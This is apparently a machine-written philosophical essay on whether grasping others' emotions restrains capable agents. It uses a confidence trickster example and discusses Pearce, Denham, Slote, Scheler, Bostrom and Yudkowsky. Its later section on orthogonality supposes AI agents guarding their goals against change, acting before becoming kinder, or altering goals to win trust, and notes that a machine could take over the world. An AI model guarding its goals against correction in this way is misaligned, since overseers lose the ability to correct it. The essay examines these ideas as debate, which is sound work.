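# Whether understanding others' emotions constrains what a capable agent pursues

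## What it means to understand an emotion, and to be limited by it

Empathy is a loose name for several capacities people use to respond to what others feel. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, or "feeling into". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry recounts that David Hume and Adam Smith had already discussed much the same phenomena under the name of sympathy. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (Utanğaç and Lander, 2026) cites a review that found 43 of them. Whether an agent able to grasp what others feel will be less willing to hurt them, as many people assume, depends a good deal on which of these capacities is meant. This matters for artificial agents as well as for people, since a machine might acquire some of the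 capacities without the rest.

A confidence trickster and a district nurse might visit the same widow in the same week, notice the second cup by the kettle and the way she keeps prolonging the conversation, and both correctly conclude that she is lonely. The nurse arranges for a neighbour to call in on Thursdays. The trickster comes back with flowers and, a month later, asks for her savings. If anything, he has read her more closely than the nurse has, since his living depends on it. Accuracy therefore can't explain the difference between them, unless there is a kind of understanding that it fails to capture.

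### Kinds of empathy

Both visitors have cognitive empathy, which means correctly working out what another person feels, by any method and whether or not one feels anything oneself. Someone who infers from a woman's diagnosis of depression that she is sad has cognitive empathy in this sense, though the label may be misleading, according to the Stanford entry, because "empathy" suggests knowing from the inside how a person feels. Cognitive empathy is close to what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and predict their behaviour from them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, the psychoanalyst Heinz Kohut used "empathy" in a related way, for a method of gathering data about another person's inner life. A swindler can use such data just as well as an analyst can.

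Affective empathy is coming to feel something like what another person feels, because they feel it. The philosopher Alison Denham traces its growth in steps in *Empathy and Moral Motivation*, starting with resonance, the automatic echo of another's expression or mood. Infants copy their caregivers' facial expressions within hours of birth, and adults catch panic from a crowd, without any thought that the feeling began in someone else. Attunement begins when the person has that thought and takes the echoed feeling to be about the other person and to carry information about them.

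If the feeling is unpleasant, attunement can develop into either personal distress or empathic concern. Personal distress is discomfort at another's suffering that makes one want relief for oneself. Denham's examples are the person who guiltily bins a charity's appeal with its pictures of starving children, or who changes the channel when refugees appear. Empathic concern is a feeling for another person that includes wanting them to fare well for their own sake. On one reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan, the priest and the Levite felt the injured man's suffering and crossed the road to escape it, while the Samaritan's distress turned into concern. A nurse who felt the widow's loneliness too keenly might similarly start cutting her visits short to escape it.

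Denham reserves the term "empathic concern" for concern that grows out of attunement. Other writers use it for concern whatever its source, which is a safer starting point because it leaves open whether concern requires shared feeling. Denham's example of an overworked nurse suggests that it may not, at least from moment to moment. The nurse is too exhausted to feel anything with her patients, but she still wants them to recover. The Stanford entry calls the relation between affective empathy and concern contingent. Recognizing with detachment that someone is in need may be enough to produce concern, while even intense shared feeling may not produce it.

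People can also feel an emotion opposed to another person's, such as pleasure at their pain. This is called affective dissonance, and the psychologists David Vachon and Donald Lynam included a separate scale for it in their 2016 questionnaire, the Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy. EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures, reproduces the full questionnaire, which includes the statements "I enjoy seeing strangers get scared" and "When my friends are having a good time I often get angry". The trickster need not be like this; he may feel nothing about the widow. But someone who enjoys others' fear has to recognise it first, and will enjoy it more reliably as he gets better at recognising it.

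*Responding to the emotions of others* (Blair, 2005) divides empathy into cognitive, motor and emotional forms. Motor empathy is the automatic copying of faces, voices and postures. Blair argues that the three forms depend on partly separable neural systems, and that people with psychopathy, a personality pattern of callousness, lack of remorse and antisocial behaviour, are clearly impaired only in the emotional form.

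In ordinary life, though, the parts of empathy usually occur together. *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of daily experience in which taking another's perspective, catching their emotion and feeling concern for them each occurred without the others only 5% of the time. This helps explain why the popular assumption feels natural, but it does not show that the parts have to occur together, in people or in anything else.

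### What a limit could be

If understanding the widow does hold the trickster back, it could do so by ruling out a goal, so that he can no longer pursue getting rich at her expense, whatever the sum. The political philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side-constraints. As a Pomona College course page explains the idea, an innocent person's rights determine what others may do, and people do not trade those rights against other benefits. There is some psychological support for limits that work this way. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* cites work suggesting that people drop harmful actions by default from the options they consider.

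A weaker limit would make an agent count harm against a plan. The trickster would still want the money and still consider theft, but he would give up some profit to spare the widow some grief. Or his final goal, meaning what he wants for its own sake, might change. He would then want her to be less lonely and would no longer be after her savings.

A simple model helps to keep these possibilities apart. Imagine an agent that gives every available action a score and takes the action with the highest:

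score = G − w × H

Suppose an agent scores each action as G − wH, where G is progress towards its goal, H is its estimate of the suffering the action would cause, and w is the weight it gives that suffering. This is a simplification and doesn't assume that people calculate such scores. Say a trickster can take all of a widow's savings (G = 10, H = 8), sell her an overpriced insurance policy (G = 4, H = 1), or leave her alone (zero for both). If w is 0, he takes the savings. If w is 1, taking the savings scores 2 and selling the policy scores 3, so he sells her the policy. If w is 5, both schemes score below zero, so he leaves her alone.

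Better understanding makes H more accurate. If the trickster had thought that losing the money would only annoy her, and had put H at 2, the theft would have scored 8 with w at 1. Once he sees what the savings mean to her, he switches to the policy. The same discovery changes nothing if w is 0, and it makes the theft more attractive if w is negative, as it is for someone who enjoys her distress. Understanding can also raise G, since the flowers work because he knows she is lonely.

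In these terms, adding a cost means setting w above zero, ruling out a goal means removing the theft from the list before scoring starts, and adding a final goal means changing G itself. Once the trickster has gone home, a cost gives him no reason to do anything more, because leaving the widow alone already brings H to zero. If he had the final goal that she fare well, he would ring the neighbour.

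The idea of a weight on other people's welfare is an old one in economics. Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), supposed that a person with some sympathy for a partner in a contract tries to maximise his own utility plus the partner's utility multiplied by a coefficient of sympathy. Psychologists now estimate something similar from real choices. In experiments that Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3-D*, describe, volunteers chose between options that paired more money for themselves with more painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. The value of the more harmful option came out as

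V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the extra shocks and κ (kappa) the volunteer's aversion to harm. Dividing through by 1 − κ turns this into the simple model, with w equal to κ/(1 − κ). At κ = 0, as *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* puts it, people will accept any number of shocks to increase profits; as κ approaches 1 they will pay more and more to avoid a single one. A version of the formula correctly predicted 84% of choices in one of that paper's studies and 85% in the other.

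The volunteers knew how many shocks each option carried, so they had little to work out about H and differed mostly in the weight they gave it. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* gives each person more than one weight, fitting a separate κ for each recipient, and again for choices about gaining money and choices about losing it. On average, people demanded more money to shock the stranger than to shock themselves. Yu and colleagues caution that κ is only an exchange rate between money and pain, and that it doesn't explain what produces that rate. In a brain-imaging study they discuss, people who were especially protective of the stranger showed weaker brain responses to the money they would have earned by causing the stranger pain, but no stronger responses to the pain itself.

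The dispute over empathy is largely about what sets w, but some philosophers would reject that framing because they don't accept the split between H and w. Denham's distinction between two capacities helps explain why. Someone can grasp another's pain conceptually, in great detail, without being moved by it. Representing the pain empathically means undergoing something with part of its character, so the representation is itself painful to some degree. If only the empathic kind counts as full understanding, then no agent can have a perfect H and a w of zero, and the trickster's H is just a number that falls short of full understanding.

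### How researchers measure empathy

Most studies of adults rely on questionnaires. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, among the most widely used, has 28 statements, seven each on perspective taking, empathic concern, personal distress and the tendency to imagine oneself into fiction. Some older scales had much stranger items, such as "I prefer a shower to a tub bath", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measuring Empathy* supplement quotes from a 1969 scale of cognitive empathy. Newer scales still blur important distinctions. Vachon and Lynam's "affect resonance" scale, for example, includes "I often try to help people feel better when they are upset", which is nearer to concern than to shared feeling, so a high score for affective empathy may reflect either.

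Other researchers test ability directly. Utanğaç and Lander used the Multifaceted Empathy Test, in which participants look at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations and choose which of four descriptions fits each person's state. They then rate from 0 to 9 how far they empathise with the person, so the affective half of the test still relies on self-report. *Empathic accuracy in individuals at ultra-high risk for psychosis* describes a version of the empathic accuracy task in which participants watch someone tell a personal story and turn a dial to show how positive or negative the speaker feels. Their score is the correlation between their ratings and the speaker's own.

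Heart rate, skin conductance, facial movement and brain scans are harder to fake than answers on a questionnaire, but they are hard to interpret. A racing heart may accompany shared fear, concern for the frightened person or a wish to leave the room.

Researchers report the strength of a relation or difference as an effect size. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an r of .10 accounts for 1%. With an r of .10, if both scores follow a bell curve, a person in the top half on one measure has about a 53% chance of being in the top half on the other. For differences between two groups, researchers use d, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), or g, which is d corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small,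 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* cites a g of −0.79 for emotion recognition after traumatic brain injury, which means that, if scores follow a bell curve, the average patient scores below about 79% of the comparison group.

Murphy and Lilienfeld's *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in their performance on tasks. Ratings of affective empathy predicted performance about as poorly. Utanğaç and Lander also asked their 227 participants to recognise emotions in moving faces. People who did well on the photograph task tended to do better at this too, but their questionnaire scores for cognitive empathy were not associated with their performance. Sunahara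 and colleagues, with 2,376 participants across three studies, also found little sign of a link between self-ratings and performance. How easily people recognised their own emotions better predicted their skill at recognising other people's.

People may not know how well they read others, and they may overstate their empathy because it is an attractive trait. Patients with brain injuries report fewer deficits than their friends and families see in them. *Measures of empathy and compassion* also raises the possibility that questionnaires and tasks measure different things altogether. Someone may often try to take another person's perspective but do it badly, while a trickster may be very good at it but rarely do it except to deceive people. In either case, a questionnaire is weak evidence of what a person can detect, and so is a finding that callous people "lack cognitive empathy" if it rests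 on their own descriptions of themselves.

### Four views

Some philosophers hold that fully understanding a person's suffering includes being moved by it, so the trickster, though shrewd, has missed something about the widow. Others hold that an agent can use understanding to pursue whatever goal it already has. This view fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A third group agrees that knowledge alone restrains nobody but holds that shared feeling does, so the nurse is kind because she feels some of the widow's loneliness herself. A fourth view is that restraint comes mainly from rules, reasons and other emotions such as guilt and anger, so a person who feels little of what others feel may still have plenty to hold them back.

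## The view that fully understanding suffering means being moved by it

The trickster knows that the widow is lonely, roughly how long she has been lonely and what she would give for company, so it isn't obvious what, if anything, he has failed to understand about her. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), an essay by the philosopher David Pearce, implies that he doesn't know what her loneliness feels like from the inside, and that he could not rob her so lightly if he did. Pearce hopes that biotechnology will one day abolish suffering, and his essay is mostly about future minds far more intelligent than ours. He thinks that a mind which was intelligent in every respect would be benevolent because of what it understood, without anyone having to add benevolence separately.

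### Pearce's argument

Pearce doesn't lay the argument out in steps, but it comes to something like this:

1. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it represents the world adequately.
2. What experiences feel like is part of the world.
3. An agent represents a pain adequately only if it feels that pain.
4. An agent that feels a pain as its own is moved to stop it.
5. So an agent that fully understood every point of view could not wantonly hurt anyone.

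Pearce supports the opening premise in *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?* by arguing that IQ tests are "mind-blind". They leave out the ability to read other minds, which he says did more than anything else to make humans the most cognitively successful species. He also holds that experience is part of the world and that a person's agony is an objective feature of nature, so he considers failing to grasp it an intellectual failure as well as a moral one.

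The claim that one must feel a pain to represent it depends on distinguishing a mind's formal properties, which a computer program might capture, from its subjective properties, or what it is like to have that mind. An agent could perfectly represent the formal properties and still miss the subjective ones entirely. Pearce uses the term "full-spectrum superintelligence" only for a mind that has mastered both, and *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (Pearce, 2020) still defines it that way.

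Pearce's model for such a mind is mirror-touch synaesthesia. People with this condition feel a touch on their own body when they see somebody else touched, and *A new perceptual paradigm to investigate the visual remapping* puts them at 1.6% of the population. Pearce says a mirror-touch synaesthete who sees you cut yourself is liable to feel pain as acute as yours. He imagines a mind with a generalised form of the condition, which would feel all the pains and pleasures of every sentient being, so that hurting somebody else would be much like hurting itself.

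Pearce concedes that some sociopaths do very well on IQ tests and know that their victims suffer but don't care. He replies that they know it only in the formal way, and that ordinary people share the same deficit to a lesser degree. He also accepts that a machine with no experience at all could do enormous harm. Its programmers might set it to convert all the matter in the world into something blissful or something wretched, and it could neither know the difference nor care about it. He also doesn't promise that a benevolent superintelligence would be especially friendly to humans. It might not want meat-eating humans around in their present form, and it might rebuild them into something happier.

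### Murdoch, Denham and the rule book

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) reached a similar position without considering superintelligence. As Gomes (2026) explains in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, she started from Freud's picture of the mind as an egocentric system. Such a mind easily sees other people as it fears or wishes them to be. According to *The Political Significance of Murdoch's Moral Thought*, she identified goodness with the ability to see people without this distortion, and she linked this ability to love. In her best-known example, a woman who thinks her daughter-in-law common and undignified makes an effort to look again, and comes to see her as unaffected and vivacious. The woman has the same facts as before but sees a different pattern in them.

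It matters to Murdoch's case that the loving look is also the more accurate one. Michael Slote, a philosopher who puts empathy at the centre of ethics, has doubts about this. In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier* (2010), he points out that love makes people less willing than an impartial judge to believe ill of someone. The mother-in-law began with a prejudice against the young woman, so looking kindly helped to correct it. Without that prejudice, the same kindness might have misled her.

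Murdoch also held that seeing truly leads to acting rightly. Denham (2011), in *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation*, treats this as a form of motivational internalism, the claim that one cannot sincerely make a moral judgment without being moved by it to some degree. Internalists accept that the motivation may be slight, so a man can judge that he ought to visit his mother, feel some desire to go, and still stay at home. Externalists think that a moral judgment moves only people who also have a suitable desire, such as a general wish to do the right thing.

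Denham separates a conceptual version of internalism from an empirical one. On the conceptual version, being moved is part of holding a moral belief, so someone who isn't moved at all doesn't hold it, even if he says he does. The empirical version is that people who hold moral beliefs are moved by them, a claim that research could disprove.

Neither version settles the case of the widow, because internalism is a claim about moral judgments and the trickster may not be making any. He could understand her loneliness completely without ever asking whether it is wrong to exploit it. Denham connects understanding to moral judgment by arguing that our basic moral judgments about how to treat people grow out of recognising their hopes, fears and needs, and that recognising these properly already involves responding to them.

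To explain "properly", she compares moral perception with looking at pictures. Most people who look at a still life see apples in a bowl. Someone with damage to the right side of the brain might see only lines and patches of colour. He could still learn to use a very long rule book, which gave the outlines of familiar objects as grid coordinates, to work out correctly that the canvas shows a bowl of apples, without ever seeing the apples. Similarly, a person who can't hear harmony could memorise which notes count as consonant together. Small children go through a stage like this with morality, when they can tell that an action counts as naughty because it makes the baby cry.

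Denham thinks that people with psychopathy remain at this stage in understanding suffering. She calls them "distress egocentrists", people whose representations of another's suffering consistently leave out what it is like for the sufferer. They can name the suffering correctly, and may pass a test that requires them to name it.

The philosopher Shaun Nichols had drawn the opposite lesson from psychopathy. He relied on experiments by James Blair, in which psychopathic prisoners did as well as others on tests of theory of mind but showed weak bodily responses to other people's distress. Nichols concluded that their understanding is intact and only the feeling is missing, as an externalist would expect. Denham replies that the tests mostly concern "cool" states such as beliefs and intentions, which people can attribute to others without feeling them. She adds that psychopaths do less well with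 fear and sadness.

Her best evidence comes from another of Blair's experiments. He gave prisoners stories in which somebody broke a rule, and asked how serious the breach was, whether an authority could have permitted it and what was wrong with it. Non-psychopathic prisoners distinguished between harming someone, which they thought wrong whatever the authorities said, and breaking a convention, such as by wearing a clown suit to court. Psychopathic prisoners tended to treat conventions as being as fixed as the rules against harm. When they explained why harming people was wrong, they mentioned the victim's welfare less often, and more often said that it was socially unacceptable or would cause too much trouble.

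These do sound like answers from a rule book. Denham notes that life in a high-security prison, where staff enforce the curfew as strictly as the ban on assault, might blur the distinction for anyone, but the comparison prisoners were also serving life sentences and still drew it. A more serious difficulty is that an externalist can explain the result too. A man who fully understood that his victim was in pain, but didn't care, might also fail to think of it when asked what was wrong with hitting people. Some of the studies in this area also had only ten people in each group.

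Nichols also appealed to autistic children. They had trouble with theory of mind, but they distinguished harm from breaches of convention as well as other children did, and they responded almost normally to pictures of people in distress. If they were moved without understanding, being moved must depend on something other than understanding. Denham answers that these children understood more than Nichols allowed. Many autistic children can tell that someone who gets what he wants will be happy, and their consistent difficulty is with attributing false beliefs.

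In *Caring and Empathy*, Driver (2010) raised a version of the same challenge to Slote, objecting that autistic people can act well or badly in the full moral sense despite a deficit in empathy. Slote replied that picking up social cues is a skill, and that a person without it may still feel for someone who is hurt once another person explains this. A blind person can likewise be moved by a novel in Braille. This seems right, but it fits badly with Murdoch's picture, because it means that a plain report of someone's pain can move a person who would not have perceived it.

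### Slote on sharing distress

Slote argues that shared feeling brings a motive to help, and he thinks this argument needs no experiments. In *Between Psychology and Philosophy* (Slote, 2020), he begins with a father who catches his daughter's enthusiasm for stamp collecting. The father comes to feel enthusiastic about stamps, not merely cheerful, because her feeling has an object and he takes in that object along with the feeling.

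Suppose a woman is distressed by a pain in her arm. Being distressed by a pain includes wanting it to stop. Someone who comes to share her distress, including what it is about, is also distressed by the pain in her arm, so he wants that pain to stop. He will try to help her unless he has a stronger motive, such as escaping sudden danger. Psychologists treat the link between empathy and altruism as a causal one that might not have held. Slote believes that they have overlooked a stronger connection, and that nobody could fully share another's distress without having some wish to relieve it.

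He contrasts this with merely inferring from her behaviour that she is in pain, which gives knowledge about the pain without acquaintance with it. Everything the trickster knows about the widow may be inferred in this way. In Slote's view, people who lack empathy altogether are even worse off, because a psychopath cannot fully understand a moral claim, just as a blind person cannot fully understand redness.

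The weak point in the argument is what a feeling is about once another person catches it. The woman is distressed by her own pain. If the bystander catches her distress in just that form, he is distressed by a pain of his own, and he can deal with it by leaving the room, as people in personal distress often do. If instead he is distressed that she is in pain, he has a motive to help, but he also seems to care about her already, and Slote has not shown that sharing her feeling made him care. Slote can answer that a person who walks away caught only part of the feeling. That reply would save the argument but limit it to far fewer cases of shared feeling than he suggests.

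The argument also applies to feelings other than distress. The philosopher Annette Baier asked whether, on Slote's account, people can empathise with a rapist's pleasure. Slote answered that a normal person might share it for a moment, but that the rapist's coldness towards his victim would chill them and the sharing would stop. That is believable of people, but it relies on their concern for the victim, which they did not get from sharing the rapist's pleasure. A mind that understood every point of view would contain both his pleasure and her suffering. It could weigh one against the other, and her suffering would presumably be much greater, but it would have to do this weighing in addition to understanding them both.

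In the nineteenth century, Arthur Schopenhauer thought that another person's suffering can move me directly only if the difference between us has to some extent disappeared, so that I want his good as immediately as I want my own. But he denied that compassionate people imagine themselves to be the one in pain. He wrote that we never lose the conviction that the other person is the sufferer, and that we feel the pain as his. He admitted that psychology could not explain how this was possible and looked to metaphysics for the answer. He also counted malice, the desire for another's pain, as a basic human motive alongside egoism and compassion, so he can't have thought that awareness of suffering always moves people to relieve it.

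### Testing the premises

Pearce ties intelligence to adequate representation, but also calls intelligence a folk concept with no agreed definition. Pearce grants that people commonly use the word to mean an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent that is intelligent in that sense has to represent suffering only as well as its goals require. The trickster needs to predict what the widow will do when he brings flowers, and may be able to do so without knowing what it is like to be her.

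Pearce replies that he expects a machine without experience to be poor at predicting conscious creatures, and so vulnerable to cunning humans, though he admits that his case for this isn't decisive. In the comments on an online reprint, *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the site's author, who is sympathetic to Pearce, agrees that a machine with no experience could take over the world, and says only that it would be unable to explore unfamiliar kinds of experience. If this is right, Pearce's argument could be sound and still not constrain some of the most capable agents possible.

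The view depends mainly on the premise that an agent must feel a pain to represent it adequately. Representations don't usually share the properties of what they represent; a map of a mountain isn't steep. Defenders can answer that pain is a special case. As Pearce mentions, some mutations in a gene called SCN9A leave people unable to feel pain. A doctor with such a mutation could learn everything in the textbooks about burns. If gene therapy then allowed her to feel pain, and she touched a hot stove, she would surely learn something new. So there does seem to be a fact about what pain is like, which a well-informed mind can miss.

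But the example supports less than Pearce needs. Once the doctor knows what a burn is like, she can recognise one in a patient the next day without her own hand hurting. She had to feel pain once to know what it is like, but it doesn't follow that she has to feel every pain she understands. The trickster has probably been lonely himself, and he may know exactly what loneliness is like and be using that knowledge.

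Denham's claim is weaker than Pearce's, since her empathic observer takes on only part of the other person's distress. This is closer to ordinary experience, as most people wince a little when they picture a burn, but it offers less protection because a person can wince and carry on with what they were doing. Sharing distress in this way may also be peculiar to creatures like us. Gordon Worley, commenting on the reprint of Pearce's argument, objected that humans understand others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, and that a superintelligence might not work that way.

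Mirror-touch synaesthesia supports the premise less than it first appears to. *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* (Banissy and Ward, 2013) explains that when people watch someone in pain, parts of the brain involved in feeling pain become active, but most of them feel no pain. So most people seem to represent others' sensations without consciously having them. According to *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, researchers have two explanations for the exceptions, which may both be true: the touch regions of the brain are overactive, or the person draws an unusually weak line between self and other and so attributes other people's experiences to themselves. On the second explanation, synaesthetes feel more because they mistake whose sensation it is. Pearce would resist calling this an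 error, since he regards the sense that the world centres on oneself as a delusion. But he would then need a further premise about personal identity, which is at least as controversial as anything else in the argument.

Earlier research had linked mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel the touch they see on others, to greater empathy. In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) tested the largest group of synaesthetes studied at the time and found no such link. They also found that the condition can occur together with autism. The one real example Pearce offers therefore gives him little support, though these findings don't refute him, because he has in mind something far richer than feeling a touch.

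"Feeling someone's pain" covers more than one experience. *Individual Differences in Vicarious Pain Perception* distinguishes people who, when they watch a video of someone in pain, feel it in the same part of their own body from those who feel a general, emotional kind of pain. Viewers in either group might want to help or to switch off the video.

Even an agent that felt every pain as its own and was moved to stop it might still cause some. People run marathons and go to the dentist, accepting pain of their own for the sake of other things. In the simple model, G − wH, an agent that felt the widow's suffering exactly as it feels its own would set w at 1. At that weight, the trickster gave up on stealing her savings but still sold her the overpriced insurance.

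This is why the word "wantonly" matters so much in Pearce's conclusion. He rules out cruelty for its own sake and harm through indifference, but not harm that serves a larger purpose. Pearce himself worries about that kind of harm. He thinks idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and he has in mind compassionate people who conclude that life contains too much suffering and who know how to build biological weapons.

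### Whether the conclusion is true by definition

A critic might object that these claims are true by definition. Pearce would deny that a brilliant but callous mind was a full-spectrum superintelligence, because a full-spectrum superintelligence by definition grasps what suffering is like, and on his view grasping that means caring. A similar worry about the word "intelligence" arose in his 2013 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Denham acknowledges that her own account relies partly on definition. She calls it a conceptual truth that basic moral judgments motivate, since she defines them partly by how they arise, and she accepts that she needs a separate argument to show that nobody can be morally competent without them.

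Defenders can fairly reply that they haven't invented what callous people supposedly lack. The doctor who could not feel pain was missing a fact about the world, however anyone defines "understanding". Her ignorance would also show in ways unrelated to kindness. Before the gene therapy, she could not have said from her own knowledge whether a new kind of pain was more like a burn or a cramp.

That suggests a way to tell a real gap in understanding from one that exists only by definition. A real gap should lead to mistakes other than a failure to care. Denham's version does better than Pearce's on this test because she points to specific mistakes, about who is frightened or sad and about why it is wrong to hurt people. If callous people reliably make these mistakes, her account has support that doesn't depend on how anyone defines "understanding". But suppose a trickster made none of them.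 He foresaw everything the widow would feel when she found her account empty, could explain why it was wrong to do that to her, and emptied it anyway. The only evidence that he had failed to understand her would then be that he robbed her.

Pearce suggests that, compared with a mind that felt all suffering as its own, ordinary people are perhaps all "quasi-sociopaths". The nurse who visits the widow also falls short of that standard, since she doesn't feel the widow's loneliness as if it were her own. Yet she has no inclination to take the widow's savings, so something other than full understanding in Pearce's sense must keep her from taking them.

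## The view that understanding serves whatever goal an agent has

A simpler explanation of the nurse's honesty is that, unlike the trickster, she doesn't want to get rich at the widow's expense. On this view, an agent uses its understanding of another person to pursue whatever goals it already had. Philosophers made this point about cruel people long before anyone applied it to machines.

### Cruelty, comfort and deception

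The German philosopher Max Scheler, writing in the early twentieth century, thought that moral philosophers kept confusing the grasp of another person's feeling with fellow-feeling, which means feeling sorrow at their sorrow or joy at their joy. He pointed out that it makes sense to tell someone you can see just how they feel but have no pity for them. Novelists and historians must be very good at grasping feelings, but they don't have to sympathize with the people they write about.

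Scheler thought this grasp takes in the quality of the feeling, much as a person can hear a melody in memory when nothing is playing, and isn't a cold inference. It is also distinct from sharing the feeling, since someone can understand a drowning man's terror without being even slightly terrified. *I Feel You*, a modern defence of Scheler's account, describes empathy as an immediate awareness of another's emotion that doesn't require having the emotion oneself. If such awareness exists, a person can know what someone's pain is like without feeling any of it, which Pearce and Denham both deny.

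Scheler's clearest case was the cruel person, who perceives his victim's pain and enjoys it more as he feels it increase. Scheler contrasted him with people in severe melancholia, who may be so absorbed in their own feelings that they hardly notice anyone else's. A brutal person is aware of what others feel but disregards it. Someone who mistook a man for a block of wood, and treated him accordingly, would not count as brutal. In the simple model, score = G − wH, w is zero for the brutal person and negative for the cruel person, but both have some estimate of H.

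Pearce replies, in online comments he later collected as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), that anyone who finds another creature's panic enjoyable has misrepresented it. He argues that the observer's own opioids have distorted the representation, as they do for a masochist who watches a video of someone being degraded against their will. Pearce is right that panic isn't enjoyable for the one who panics, but a cruel person needn't think it is. He enjoys the fact that his victim finds it horrible, and would probably be disappointed if he came to believe that the victim was having a pleasant time.

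Kohut describes empathy as a way of gathering data, an idea that has nothing to do with cruelty. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychoanalyst listens closely enough to become immersed in another person's emotional life. The encyclopedia calls psychoanalysis a relatively value-neutral inquiry, though its findings can matter to ethics, for instance when they concern whether a patient's character is coherent enough to resist cheating or gambling. An analyst normally also wants the patient to get better, but Kohut's definition of empathy does not include that wish.

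Driver applies the same thought to the everyday skill of putting oneself in someone else's position. A deceiver needs it to judge what the victim would find plausible, just as someone comforting a friend needs it to judge what would help. The autistic people in her objection to Slote, by contrast, may care a great deal about others' suffering but have trouble getting the information that would let them help. If she is right, people can have this information without caring, and can also care while having little of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one contains the other.

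In 2015 the anthropologists Nils Bubandt and Rane Willerslev complained that scholars of empathy had largely ignored its link with deception, and they discussed two cases in which people entered into another's perspective in order to deceive. Hunters do something similar. According to Works in Progress' *on the origins of empathy for other species*, researchers who searched a large database of ethnographies found hundreds of examples, from 147 cultures, of hunters mimicking or deceiving their prey. The Yupik people of St. Lawrence tell stories about carvings on the undersides of their boats that lured entranced whales into position for the harpoon.

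Throop and Zahavi (2020), in *Dark and bright empathy*, replied that Bubandt and Willerslev's definition of empathy was confused. That complaint matters less if the claim concerns only cognitive empathy, which a hunter can have without sharing the animal's feelings or caring about them. A bigger problem is that luring an animal may require very little understanding of what it feels. A hunter with a wooden decoy has to know that ducks like to land near other ducks, which he can know without knowing what it is like to be a duck. Deceiving people is better evidence, because the deceiver may have to notice the victim's doubts and adjust his story.

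### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned this view into a general claim about possible minds, which he called the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. For example, an artificial agent might be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

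Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. This definition makes the thesis fairly modest. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, and knowing that the widow warms to people who bring flowers is as useful for robbing her as for cheering her up.

The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom doesn't rely on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he argues, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He also allows that there may be objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, but an agent could lack the faculty needed for full comprehension and still plan superbly.

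Bostrom illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains as most people do, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he will mind it as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning and might, for example, find ingenious ways to move all his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

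So Bostrom could accept much of what Pearce believes about full comprehension. They disagree about machines only if an agent needs that kind of comprehension to be very capable, and nothing in Bostrom's definition suggests it does.

The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about what is logically possible, and Bostrom says it doesn't make any particular combination easy to build. Someone could accept the thesis and still expect almost all capable agents to turn out kind because of how they come into existence.

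Bostrom adds a reason to doubt that an agent would gradually become kind as it learned more. An agent with a goal usually has reason to keep it, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present one. If the trickster suspected that he would grow fond of the widow as he got to know her, he would have a reason to act before that happened. There are exceptions, since an agent might change its goals to win the trust of others who can inspect them, or might already want to become more compassionate.

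### Predicting a mind without copying it

Many people expect understanding and kindness to go together, though on this view an agent can easily have one without the other. In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Yudkowsky traces the expectation to the way human brains happen to work. A brain is too complicated for anyone to figure out from scratch, as one might a car. But our brains are similar, so we can predict another person by putting our own brain into a similar state and seeing what it does. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy". It is one method of getting cognitive empathy, and he thinks it is the only practical one for humans.

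Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" for a further step, in which a person hurts when others hurt and smiles when they smile. The other person's state then acts as a reward or a punishment, so the observer learns to seek whatever pleases them. Yudkowsky suggests that this began with parents and close relatives. The brain already had the machinery for mirroring others, so making mothers wince when their children winced was a much smaller change than giving them an abstract desire for their children to get what they want. That desire would have required some definition of "wanting". Sympathy would also have been useful among allies, because an animal that shares its friends' pain will tend to avoid making them angry.

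This history is speculative, and Yudkowsky relies heavily on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it. But his argument about machines depends only on the point that predicting a feeling and being rewarded or punished by it are separate steps, and that a designer could include the first and leave out the second.

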